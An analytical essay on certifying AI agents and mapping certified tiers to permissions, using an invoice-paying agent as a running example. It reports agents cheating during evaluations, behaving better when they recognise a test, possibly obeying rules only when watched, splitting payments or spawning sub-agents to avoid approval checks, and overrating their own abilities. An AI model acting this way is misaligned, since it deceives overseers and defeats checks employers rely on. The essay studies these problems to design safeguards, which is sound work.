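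Fifty actions are far too few to show that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails 2% of the time will complete 50 actions cleanly with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. Fifty clean actions only rule out failure rates above about 5.8%, at 95% confidence. A rolling window makes the test weaker still, because the agent effectively gets a new attempt with every action. On average, the agent with the 2% failure rate will complete a clean run of 50 after only about 87 actions. AWS's design promotes agents on a score and doesn't require clean runs, so these figures aren't its actual odds of promotion. They do suggest that a 50-action window is better for detecting that an agent has got worse than for showing that it is reliable.

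Statisticians handle repeated attempts with "anytime-valid" tests, which remain accurate even if an operator checks the result after every action and stops as soon as it looks good enough. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) uses these tests. They usually require more evidence than a single test of fixed size.

This arithmetic assumes independent runs. Agent tests often break that assumption because assessors run the same task several times, and an agent that fails a task once will tend to fail it again. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of five attempts at the same booking procedure, which succeed or fail together because most of the difficulty lies in the task. An assessor who runs 60 bills five times each gets 300 results, but if the five runs of each bill always agree, they provide only 60 independent pieces of evidence. A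 test with no failures then rules out only failure rates above about 4.9%.

The same paper shows the effect on a real certificate for using language models in place of human evaluators. The certificate was supposed to exceed its error budget at most 5% of the time, but exceeded it 17.5% of the time when the researchers resampled whole tasks instead of individual runs. They also found that 13 test tasks were too few to support any certificate.

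With a varied workload, an agent can also meet the standard while failing every case of a rare type, and more runs of the same mixture won't solve this. Suppose foreign credit notes make up 0.5% of the company's bills, and the agent gets all of them wrong and everything else right. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, so it meets the 1% standard. A certificate saying so would be true but useless for deciding whether the agent should handle a foreign credit note. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes a similar problem at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. In a trial run alongside the bank's normal process, the agent missed two matches because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Testing it on more unaccented names would not have revealed the fault.

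The assessor therefore needs enough runs for each kind of task in the certified scope. If the company wants the 1% standard to hold separately for domestic bills, foreign bills and credit notes, it needs 299 clean and independent runs of each. A broad certificate takes many runs to support, and an organisation should be suspicious of one based on only a few.

### Reliability targets, cheating and recognised tests

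A tier also means little without the success rate behind it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled human would take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50% success, but at about 3 hours for 80%. A scheme that set tiers by task length could reasonably place the same model in a tier for two-day projects or in one for three-hour tasks, depending on the success rate it required.

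Even an 80% success rate would be unacceptable for paying bills. The horizon at 99% must be shorter than at 80%, but two data points aren't enough to estimate how much shorter, and measuring it directly would take hundreds of runs at each task length. A certificate should therefore report the horizon at the success rate the employer needs, even if the resulting tier is low.

METR published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol because cheating left it unclear how to score the model. When an agent cheats in a run, an assessor can count the run as a failure, count it as a success because the agent produced the required result, or leave it out. Counting it as a failure makes the most sense for a certificate, since an employer wants an agent that can do the work by permitted means. But the assessor has to notice the cheating first, so the certificate should also explain how the assessor looked for it.

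Some models, apparently including GPT-6 Astra, recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This doesn't necessarily change their behaviour, but if an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will understate how often it fails at work. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at rate p in the rest, as it would at work. The assessor will then observe a failure rate of (1 − r)p. If r is 50%, 299 clean runs show only that p is below 2%, and if r is 90%, only that p is below 10%. If the agent recognises every test, no number of clean runs can put an upper limit on p.

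Results about conduct are more exposed to this problem than results about competence. An agent that doesn't know how to account for a foreign credit can't learn how by realising that it is in a test, but an agent might follow a rule against paying bills without approval only when it suspects it is being watched. A certificate should therefore report competence and conduct separately, and an employer should put less weight on good conduct in an artificial setting.

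AWS tries to get around the problem by mixing synthetic cases with known correct behaviour into a small share of the agent's real traffic. The system checks which tools the agent calls and in what order. These cases should be harder to recognise than a separate examination, provided they look like ordinary work, but they accumulate slowly. If one action in a hundred is a planted case, the agent has to take about 29,900 actions to produce 299 cases.

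### What voids a certificate

Certification should cover the agent as the organisation will use it. Hsu and colleagues tie each record to the model and its version, the harness, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the person accountable and when this configuration was in force. The same product poses different risks with a read-only login on a test system than with a login to live accounts. A supplier's own assessment can be part of the evidence, but it can't replace a test of the whole configuration.

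Parts that work separately can fail together. The invoice agent, for example, might use one program to read scanned bills and a language model to do the bookkeeping. Even if the program reads 99.9% of characters correctly and the model makes no mistakes with typed figures, the agent will turn credits into debts if the characters the program misses are minus signs. Teams of agents are even harder to certify. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* points out that engineers have established methods for combining guarantees about individual components, but these methods assume that a component always responds to the same message in the same way, which language models don't do.

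Even a change of instructions can greatly affect how an agent behaves. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) studied coding agents that load a "Skill", a file with instructions for a particular kind of work. When researchers replaced an old version of the file with a revised one and kept the models the same, the share of runs in which the agents took the required action rose by 23 percentage points on average. A careless revision could presumably cause a large drop.

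Changes to the model are harder to judge because they can alter decisions they weren't meant to affect. Usama and Qadir asked developers to declare in advance which inputs an update should affect, then compared the old and new models' decisions on everything else. For updates meant to teach a model a subject or a policy, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell within the declared area. One medical update changed 9.9% of the model's decisions on non-medical questions, while its accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 percentage points. Most of the changes cancelled out in the overall score, so a company that checked only that score would have seen no important change.

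Ruan suggests that an agent should need only a shortened retest after a minor update, which adjusts parameters but preserves the behaviour on which the certificate rests. A major update, which changes the architecture, would require full recertification and a new identity, and the agent's existing contracts would have to be transferred or ended. He lists this rule as research still to be done.

The problem with the rule is that someone has to classify an update before knowing its effects. Most of the updates that Usama and Qadir studied would look minor by Ruan's description, since they adjusted parameters and had a narrow purpose, but a test would still have to establish whether they preserved the certified behaviour. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* takes the opposite approach, in which any change to the code, the model version or the ontology invalidates the certificate.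 This is safer but could require thousands of new runs after a trivial correction.

Aviation offers a reasonable compromise. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the DO-330 standard for software tools presumes that a change ends a tool's approval, but the applicant can avoid requalification by showing that the change doesn't affect the relationship between the tool's outputs and the certification objectives. For the invoice agent, this would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep using the old certificate. They could easily make the case after a change to the accounting software's colour scheme, but would find it much harder after a change of model.

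Usama and Qadir's method could supply some of the evidence. It runs the old and new versions side by side on real inputs, and needs no correct answers because it only counts changed decisions. Ordinary updates mostly did badly, but when developers also trained the new model to reproduce the old one's decisions on other inputs, a few hundred to a few thousand samples were enough to certify that no more than 5% of decisions outside the declared area had changed. For payments, 5% is still a lot. The method also works only for decision-like outputs, such as choosing an account code. In open-ended chat, processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of responses even though the model was unchanged.

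A shortened retest can easily include too few runs to rule out frequent failures. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) requires a new version of a personal assistant to have at least five completed runs per harness, a low measured risk and no increase in risk over the previous version. But five clean runs of a single case rule out only failure rates above about 45%. The rule is stricter on the most serious failures, since one confirmed failure on a case designated as unauthorised disclosure blocks a version even after repair. If no version passes, the old one stays in use. AWS also retests an agent after each change to its prompt, configuration or tools, and rejects a version that makes a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test. But AWS mentions no reset of the agent's tier, so a new version that passes could inherit the permissions its predecessor earned.

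None of these rules helps if the company doesn't know its provider has changed the model. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent when its provider releases a new version, and reinstating it only after a fresh validation. That works for announced releases. To detect unannounced changes, Ruan proposes "behavioral fingerprinting", in which the operator regularly sends the model a fixed set of inputs and checks whether its responses have shifted.

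The earlier arithmetic suggests how small a change this comparison could detect. If an update changes one decision in ten, 29 comparisons will reveal at least one change with 95% probability. If it changes one in a hundred, the operator needs 299. These figures assume that the old model always gave the same answer to the same input. Real models vary, so the operator has to measure that variation first and will need more comparisons to detect a change above it. The inputs also need to include rare cases, or an update that affects only foreign credits will go unnoticed.

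The world around the agent can also change while the agent stays the same. A supplier might redesign its bills, or a government might change its tax rules. An expiry date provides some protection against changes that nobody noticed or thought relevant. Hsu and colleagues end a record's validity after a set period or on a material change, whichever comes sooner. The right period is hard to set. It could sensibly be based at first on how often the work itself changes, and a record of past drift could then justify lengthening or shortening it.

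Some parts of a certificate can remain valid when the model changes. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) distinguishes a limit enforced by the surrounding software from a validation of the model's own choices. If the software allows only certain sequences of steps and calculates every number that enters a decision, a statistical bound on those sequences can still hold after the model changes, but a validation of how the model chooses between them lapses. In accounts payable, for example, a program outside the model that blocks payments above €1,000 will still block them after an upgrade, so the company could keep that limit in place while it retests whether the upgraded agent can read a credit note.

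## Matching tiers to role permissions

A certificate can show a company what an agent does reliably, but the company still has to decide which permissions to grant on that basis. Ruan's platform has no mapping from certified capability to permissions. Several other designs contain parts of one, and the parts fit together fairly easily.

### Four conditions for a permission

*ElephantBroker* (2026), which describes a software layer for running agents, sets a minimum authority level for each administrative action. Every user or agent has an authority number. Those below 50 can create goals within their own scope, a team lead (50–69) can also manage a team's membership, and an organisation administrator (70–89) can register new users. System administrators, at 90 and above, can override any lower-level constraint. The numbers show assigned authority, so they are not evidence of competence, but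 certified tiers would work with the same kind of minimum.

Let m(p) be the minimum tier for permission p, and let k be the agent's tier. The agent qualifies for p if m(p) ≤ k. Competence alone shouldn't be enough, though, so the agent's effective permissions E are those that meet four conditions at once:

E = R ∩ Q ∩ D ∩ N

- R is the set of permissions that the agent's role carries.
- Q is the set for which its tier qualifies it, {p : m(p) ≤ k}.
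- D is the set that its principal holds and may delegate.
- N is the set that the present task needs.

The formula combines several designs, none of which contains it in full. R is ordinary role-based access control. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) applies it to a trading assistant. A portfolio manager may submit trades, a compliance officer may approve exceptions, and the software checks these entitlements each time the agent calls a service.

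D prevents people from using an agent to get around their own limits. Without it, a clerk who isn't allowed to release payments could ask the invoice agent to release one. The company is the agent's principal, but it acts through its employees, so D for a particular job is whatever the employee who assigns it is allowed to do. N is the principle of least privilege applied to one task. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes similar limits for agents that delegate to other agents. The second agent receives only the scope, budget and lifetime that the delegated work needs, and a chain of delegations can't widen the original authority.

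Because E is an intersection, a high tier cannot add a permission that the role, the principal or the task excludes. In ElephantBroker, by contrast, users above a set level near the top of the scale skip the checks on team or organisation membership. That may be reasonable for a trusted administrator, but it would be a mistake for a certified tier, because an agent certified as excellent at bookkeeping should still not have access to another company's ledger.

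### The invoice agent's permissions

The cost of a mistake is a sensible starting point for choosing m(p). Suppose the company will accept an average loss of €1 per use of a permission. The highest failure rate it can accept is then €1 divided by the cost of one mistake. That rate determines how many independent test runs the agent must complete without a failure before an assessor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is low enough.

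| Permission | Cost of a mistake | Highest failure rate | Clean runs needed | Minimum tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | €20 | 5% | 59 | 1 |
| Prepare payments | €100 | 1% | 299 | 2 |
| Release payments | €1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | €50,000 | 0.002% | about 150,000 | None |

The costs are invented, but their order is plausible. A misread bill wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time, while a wrong account number can misdirect every payment to a supplier until someone notices. No assessor is likely to run 150,000 tests of bank-detail changes, so none of the three tiers allows the agent to make them, and a person does it instead.

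Suppose a finance manager gives a tier 2 agent a bill to pay. The agent has the accounts payable role, which lets it read invoices, prepare payments and release them. The manager holds all four permissions.

| Permission | Role (R) | Tier 2 (Q) | Manager (D) | Task (N) | Effective (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
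| Release payments | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The agent can prepare the payment, but the manager has to release it. A tier 3 agent could do both. But if a junior clerk who may only read and prepare had assigned the job, the tier 3 agent would also be limited to reading and preparing. If the task were only to answer a supplier's question about the bill, the agent could only read. A permission covers a resource as well as an action, so N should include only this bill, not the rest of the ledger.

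The four conditions would still let a tier 2 agent that has never encountered a foreign credit note prepare payment for the foreign bill, because the "prepare payments" permission covers both domestic and foreign bills. The company could create a separate permission for foreign payments, but it would then need to know the agent's tier for foreign bills in particular.

### One ladder or many

An agent that can do a harder job often can't do all the easier ones, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven scores on security tasks show. A single ladder of tiers therefore loses information about which jobs an agent can do.

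Suppose agent A reads scanned bills at the tier 3 standard but handles credits only at the tier 1 standard, and agent B is the reverse. An assessor who has to give each agent one tier has three obvious choices, all of them bad:

- With the lowest score, both agents land in tier 1 and the company wastes what each does well.
- With the average, both land in tier 2. Each can then prepare payments that depend on its weak skill, where it may fail 5% of the time against a limit of 1%.
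- With the highest score, both land in tier 3 and may fail at up to 50 times the permitted rate.

The alternative is a separate tier for each activity, as Weber and Taneja propose for their apprentice agent. If c(p) is the activity that permission p involves, the condition becomes m(p) ≤ k(c(p)), where k(c) is the agent's tier in activity c. When a job involves several activities, the agent's lowest tier among them should apply. Neither A nor B should then release payment for a scanned bill that includes a credit, but A could release payment for a scanned bill that doesn't.

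Separate tiers require more testing to establish, because each activity needs its own clean runs. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each of 30 activities would take 8,970 clean runs.

### Supervision levels in medical training

Medical schools and hospitals have used per-activity levels for over a decade. An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a unit of professional work, such as taking a patient's history, that a supervisor can entrust to a trainee. The five levels on the scale associated with the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate are observing only, acting under direct supervision, acting with a supervisor available nearby, acting unsupervised, and supervising others. A trainee can be at a different level for each activity, so they might take histories alone but lead a ward round only with a supervisor in the room.

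There is a lot of research on EPAs, but much less on whether they improve anything. *Entrustable professional activities in medical education* (Fernandes, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 478 studies. Only 57 had the impact of introducing EPAs as a main focus, 21 looked at cost-effectiveness, and 10 involved a randomised trial. More than half took place at a single centre, and the reviewers rated the quality of the research as modest. Nearly half referred to improvements in teaching or assessment, but that is weak evidence without comparison groups.

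Supervisors' decisions seem to track skill. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* compared the supervision medical students received with ratings of their skills. Students trusted to work under indirect supervision were mostly rated around "competent", and those trusted to work alone were mostly rated close to "advanced". The pattern varied between activities and was clearest for those students practised most. If the same supervisors made both judgments, some agreement would be expected anyway.

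The boundaries between levels are less convincing. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* tested a checklist for observing trainees and found no clear threshold on it between the five levels. The researchers also knew of no gold standard for deciding when to entrust a task. Deciding which abilities an activity requires is hard too. According to *Relationship between epa level of supervision with their associated subcompetency milestone levels*, experts in paediatrics chose eight narrower skills as important for leading a team but lacked data to support the choice. An assessor deciding which bookkeeping tests count towards "prepare payments" would face the same problem.

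Work can be divided into specific skills or larger units. Educators who designed EPAs for family doctors in South Africa began with specific clinical skills and then moved to larger units, such as managing a primary care clinic. *Developing entrustable professional activities for family medicine training in South Africa* recommends about 30 to 40 activities for a four-year programme, because several assessors have to observe each activity in the workplace. Larger units are easier to manage, but they can hide a weakness, as a single ladder does.

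Even a narrow activity includes easy and hard cases. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* describes a student taking a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough, and raises the question of how the supervisor should adjust if the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain. The activity is the same, but the second patient may well need a more experienced doctor in the room. Supervisors often make such decisions implicitly, and often according to the needs of the clinic.

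This record is evidence that separate tiers for each activity are workable, but not that they make work safer. Some of the difficulty is specific to people, because a supervisor might watch a student lead a ward round only a handful of times, whereas an assessor can give an agent 299 foreign bills. Any weakness of per-activity tiers for agents is more likely to be in the choice of activities than in the number of observations.

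### Verification levels and human approval

A medical trainee at a higher level needs less supervision. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) applies a similar idea to Skills, the instruction packages that agents load. Metere reasons that people who must approve every irreversible action will soon approve everything by reflex, so he wants to save their attention for Skills that nobody has verified.

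Each Skill has one of four verification levels and a signed list of the kinds of action it needs, such as writing to a certain folder or making a payment. The level determines what happens when the agent attempts an irreversible action.

| Level | Evidence behind it | Irreversible action on the list | Irreversible action off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Needs human approval | Needs human approval |
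| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the Skill and vouches that it keeps to its list | Goes ahead automatically | Goes to the operator's approval process, which may involve a person |
| Tested | The Skill has also passed adversarial tests | Goes ahead, while software checks the log against actual changes | As for Declared |
| Formal | A machine-checked proof shows that the Skill keeps to its list | As for Tested | As for Declared |

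The operator sets the level before a session starts, and nothing can raise it until the next session. Metere prefers fixed levels to a continuous trust score because an agent might gradually raise its score through argument, and because a person can audit or revoke a discrete decision. He considers the formal level aspirational for now.

The four levels differ less than they seem to. For irreversible actions on the list, human approval is no longer required from the second level, so the main increase in freedom depends on one person's examination of the Skill. Testing adds a safeguard but no further freedom. The paper is also inconsistent about actions off the list. In one passage the software denies them outright, but under the rule in the table it refers them for a decision. Denial is safer if the list is meant to define what somebody verified.

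Permissions also depend on what counts as reversible. Metere counts an action as reversible if the software can restore the affected object from a recent copy without anyone else's help. Sending an email or making a payment therefore counts as irreversible. But a change to a supplier's bank details could count as reversible, since the software can put the old account number back. The change would then go ahead without approval, as all reversible actions do, even for an unverified Skill. Restoring the number wouldn't recover money already sent to the wrong account. An operator can classify the change differently, and should consider what it makes possible as well as whether the record can be restored.

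Metere's experiments test the check on the log more than the levels. In 27,000 simulated runs, the check raised no false alarms and caught every fault he planted, such as a file change with no approval on record. In a second experiment, language models from ten families wrote the requests, about half of which were adversarial. The basic version of his software blocked 76.3% of the adversarial requests and no legitimate ones. He attributes the misses to requests that didn't contain a real fault.

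The check compares only the type of action and its target, as Metere acknowledges, so an agent that pays the right supplier the wrong amount would pass. A "tested" Skill's actions therefore match its log, but it may still perform its task badly. The experiments also don't settle his central claim, because they don't measure whether reviewers pay more attention when they have fewer requests to approve. An independent study of this would be valuable, particularly because Metere works for Enclawed, which shares its name with the software.

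### Adjusting for the size of an action

A Skill's verification level is the same whether it pays one bill or a thousand. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a system that takes the size of an action into account. The system manages work orders for businesses with several brands and stores, and agents can use 85 tools in it. It first checks whether the agent's role may use the tool, then whether the records involved belong to the agent's part of the organisation. For example, a store manager's agent can search only the tickets of that manager's stores.

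Next, the software calculates a risk level. Each tool has a base level of low (0), medium (1), high (2) or critical (3), and the circumstances of the request move it up or down:

| Circumstance | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| More than 10 records affected | +1 |
| A batch of more than 5 items | +1 |
| No way to undo the action | +1 |
| Records of a different brand | +1 |
| Overwrites published content | +1 |
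| Exactly one record affected | −1 |
| Only the agent's own store affected | −1 |

The final level is the base plus the sum of the adjustments, kept between 0 and 3. A final level of 2 or more requires approval. If releasing payments has a base level of 1 and the company's branch counts as a store, a single payment within the branch comes to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent can release it without approval. A batch of 50 comes to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, so a person must approve it.

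This is closer to how a clinical supervisor thinks about the patient with chest pain, but the number of records is a poor measure of harm. Suppose changing a supplier's bank details has the highest base level, 3. If the company treats the change as reversible, one change within the branch comes to 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the formula doesn't require approval. Each tool's description also has a field for marking the tool as needing approval, which would be a better way to handle this kind of action.

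An agent could also avoid approval by accident. If it releases the 50 payments one at a time, the formula gives each a level of 0. Counting the agent's actions over a day, as well as within each request, would prevent this.

The system recorded 1,247 requests to change data over four weeks. Pan and Hou report that it raised the risk level in 18.3% of cases on average, and that 23 of these increases were unnecessary. They give an error rate of 1.84%, which is 23 divided by all requests. If the 18.3% applies to the same requests, the system raised the risk level for about 228 of them, and about one in ten of those increases was unnecessary. That seems tolerable, but the number of harmful requests that went through without approval matters more, and the escalation statistics don't include it.

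Neither the role check nor the risk formula uses the agent's competence, so two agents with the same role face the same threshold. A company with certified tiers could vary the threshold by tier, for example by requiring approval at level 1 for a tier 2 agent and at level 2 for a tier 3 agent. The tier would then affect how much an agent may do without approval, as well as which permissions it has. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

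### Permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose the company makes bank-detail changes less risky by holding the first payment to a changed account until whoever releases payments has phoned the supplier to confirm the account. A wrong change then costs perhaps €1,000, which puts the permission in tier 3.

A tier 3 agent now qualifies both to change bank details and to release payments. But the lower cost depends on somebody else making the phone call. If a forged email convinces an agent with both permissions that a supplier has a new account, the agent might change the record and also accept the email as confirmation. The formula for E allows both permissions because it is applied to each one separately, and each is acceptable alone.

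The traditional remedy is separation of duties. *Role-Based Access Controls* (2009) describes two versions. In the static version, nobody who can start a transaction may hold the role that authorises one. In the dynamic version, a person may hold both roles but can't use both on the same transaction, so the system has to check who is acting as well as their role. The trading assistant in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* uses the dynamic version. If a trade would break the client's rules and the user asks for an override, the trade waits for approval from an authorised person who did not submit it.

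Static separation fits into the formula as a list of permission combinations that no agent may hold. Checking the list only against E is not enough, because N reduces E to what one task needs. An agent could commit fraud by changing a supplier's bank details on Monday and releasing a payment to the new account on Tuesday, without E ever containing both permissions. The company should therefore check the list against all the permissions an agent can obtain through its roles, or keep a history for each supplier and bar whoever changed the account from releasing the next payment.

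An agent that can create other agents might get around this too. *L3M* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can give permissions to agents it creates but never to itself, and an arrangement in which the agent that builds a program can't run it. That helps, but an agent that creates two others and directs both may effectively hold both agents' permissions. A company should treat the three as one party when separating duties.

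Two agents built on the same model may also fail together. If a forged email fools each agent 2% of the time and their mistakes are independent, it fools both only 0.04% of the time. If they share a weakness, it could fool both 2% of the time, and the second agent would add no protection. A phone call by a person is a more useful check because a person is likely to make different mistakes from the agents.

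Some permissions are dangerous in combination because they draw on the same resource. Cuneo and colleagues argue that a decision to deploy an agent should cover the sequence of its actions and their total exposure. If their fictional banking assistant also managed investments, it should not be able to invest money that the client needs for a bill already approved. Even if the investment and the bill were both within their limits, the client could be left without the money to pay.

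Reviewing every combination is impractical, since Pan and Hou's 85 tools form 3,570 pairs and 98,770 groups of three. A company would do better to list the losses it most fears, such as a payment to a criminal's account, and work out which permissions an agent would need to cause each one.

### Agents that judge other agents' work

The mapping Ruan asks for would need to set separate minimum tiers for legislative, executive and adjudicative agents. How much harm a mistake could do is again a reasonable guide to choosing those tiers.

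An agent that carries out the work usually gets one bill wrong at a time, so the table of minimum tiers applies to it directly. An agent that sets the terms can do more damage with one error. If it writes a rule that treats credits as debts, and the company processes 500 credits of €100 each before noticing, the mistake costs €50,000. That is as much as the loss from a wrong bank account, so a person should approve such rules whatever the agent's tier.

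Judging is harder to assign to a tier because checks vary in difficulty. The medical scale puts supervising others at the top, which suggests that a judge should rank above the agents it judges, but some checks are much easier than the work itself. An agent can confirm that an account number matches the supplier's record without knowing how to book a foreign credit, whereas deciding whether another agent booked the credit correctly takes roughly the same knowledge as booking it.

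The share of errors the judge misses matters most. If the first agent gets a share e of bills wrong and the judge misses a share s of those errors, then a share e × s of all bills goes out wrong. With e at 1% and s at 10%, the result is 0.1%, the company's standard for releasing payments. A tier 2 agent paired with a judge that catches nine in ten of its errors can therefore do work the company would otherwise entrust only to a tier 3 agent.

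This could also reduce the testing needed for certification. To show both limits with 95% confidence overall, an assessor needs 368 clean runs from the first agent and a judge that catches all 36 planted errors. That is 404 tests, compared with 2,995 for a single agent. The assessor also has to include correct bills, since a judge that rejects everything would catch every error.

The saving depends on planted errors that resemble the first agent's real ones, but an agent that completes 368 runs without a failure provides no examples to copy. If the judge and the first agent both misunderstand foreign credits, the judge may miss every real error even if it catches all the planted ones. A judge's certificate should therefore specify which agents' work it covers. A judge that makes different mistakes from the first agent can be more useful here than one from a higher tier.

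A judge also needs to be independent of the agents it judges. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends placing the logs and the assessment of evidence under a separate executive agent, because evidence is weaker if the observed agents control it. Smaller organisations could use separate keys, outside auditors or read-only observers. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) separates proposing an action from deciding on it and issuing the authority for it. It also warns that even a perfectly reliable judge will reach a false verdict if the agent under review supplies false information. The judge should therefore get the supplier's account number from the company's records, not from the agent that prepared the payment.

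*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a later version of Ruan's design, largely avoids the question of a judge's tier because humans adjudicate. Agents write the rules, and conventional software carries them out. The platform's own "clerk" agents have fixed institutional duties and cannot legislate or vote. One of them, the Regulator, inspects the process and prepares briefings on the evidence. If the human adjudicators rely on those briefings, they may never see an error that the Regulator overlooks, so the company running the platform would still have reason to test the Regulator on planted errors.

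## Recognising that a task is beyond the agent's scope

Even if the company gives its agent a separate tier for each activity, a person or system still has to identify which activity a bill involves. If the foreign bill is treated as an ordinary payment, the agent's low tier for foreign credits has no effect.

### Missing permission and missing skill

A task can exceed an agent's scope because it needs an action the agent isn't permitted to take. The tier 2 invoice agent, for example, may prepare a payment but not release one. A gate is a check outside the model that permits or blocks an action before it takes effect. It can compare a request to release a payment with the agent's permissions and block it without any knowledge of bookkeeping.

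A task can also require more skill than the agent is certified for, even if every action it involves is permitted. To prepare the foreign payment, the agent reads a document, enters an amount and saves a draft, just as it does for a domestic bill. A permission check receives the same three requests in both cases, so it doesn't detect that the foreign bill is harder.

Other tasks start within scope and grow out of it. For example, the agent finds that a domestic bill is €40 higher than its purchase order. It searches the supplier's emails, finds a claimed price increase, opens the contract to check the claim, and ends up interpreting a clause about inflation. Each step follows sensibly from the last, but the agent isn't certified to interpret contracts.

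A task can expand further when an agent works for longer without a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works without interruption. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lengthened from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before shortening somewhat.

### Checks on the task and its inputs

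One option is to classify each task before the agent starts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes features for this purpose, including the task's complexity and uncertainty, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether anyone can undo it.

The invoice agent could start with a simpler check, because its certified scope already lists the conditions a bill must meet: a domestic supplier, one currency and a purchase order. A short program could compare every bill with that list, and the foreign bill would fail on all three. This check needs few resources and is probably the most useful one available. It fails if the software misreads the currency, or if a bill is unusual in a way that nobody listed. For example, it would pass a domestic supplier's bill for a deposit that the company should set against later deliveries.

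Classifying tasks beforehand also misses those that grow during the work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed essential information from database tasks and counted how many of the gaps a model asked about. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Most of the gaps became apparent only after work had begun.

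A blocked action is a clear signal, but it may come late or not at all. If an agent books a credit as a debt and then tries to release the payment, the gate stops the payment only after the agent has made the mistake. An agent interpreting a contract may need only read permission, so no gate would stop it. A competent agent can also be blocked because it has the wrong role.

A more general check statistically compares each new input with those in the test set and flags it if it looks different. But an input's difficulty doesn't always match how unusual it looks. A routine bill could trigger the check because the supplier has a new letterhead, while a credit that differs from a charge only by a minus sign could look normal.

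### Models' estimates of their own success

The agent reads the whole bill, but it may still overestimate its ability to handle it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would pass from tasks they would fail.

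In a second experiment, each model could accept or decline nine contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 if it solved the task and cost $1 if it failed. The tasks were chosen so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were reasonable given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Even the models that improved did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts, and they got little better at picking tasks they could solve.

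Barkan and colleagues also gave models longer programming tasks and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every use of a tool. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a task. An agent may therefore become less likely to give a warning as its task grows out of scope.

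In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked a fresh agent, built on the same model that had done the work, to judge the finished work on 100 harder programming tasks. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer predicted a 73% success rate, but the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when the true rate was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%.

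Overconfidence by itself is fairly easy to correct. If the agent gets only 80% of bills right when its confidence estimate is 95%, the company can treat 95% as 80%. When Kaddour and colleagues statistically adjusted GPT's estimates in this way, the average calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the adjustment leaves the order of the estimates the same, so it doesn't help the company identify which bills the agent will get wrong.

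The agents' estimates also did a poor job of ranking successes above failures. One measure of this is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Estimates that agents made before starting work scored between 0.53 and 0.64, and ordinary reviews of the finished work scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made during the work were no more useful as a warning. GPT's and Claude's confidence usually fell as they progressed, but it fell by about as much on tasks they went on to solve as on tasks they failed.

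These experiments used older models, but more recent results are similar. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares how well small and large models estimate their own chances of success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. All of them overestimated their success rates, by amounts ranging from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder of the two test sets, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates dropped.

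Asking an agent how it would behave doesn't seem to work either. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) had models predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as whether they would misuse a tool. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. So an invoice agent that says it will stop at unfamiliar bills may be describing how AI agents behave in general, not how it would behave itself.

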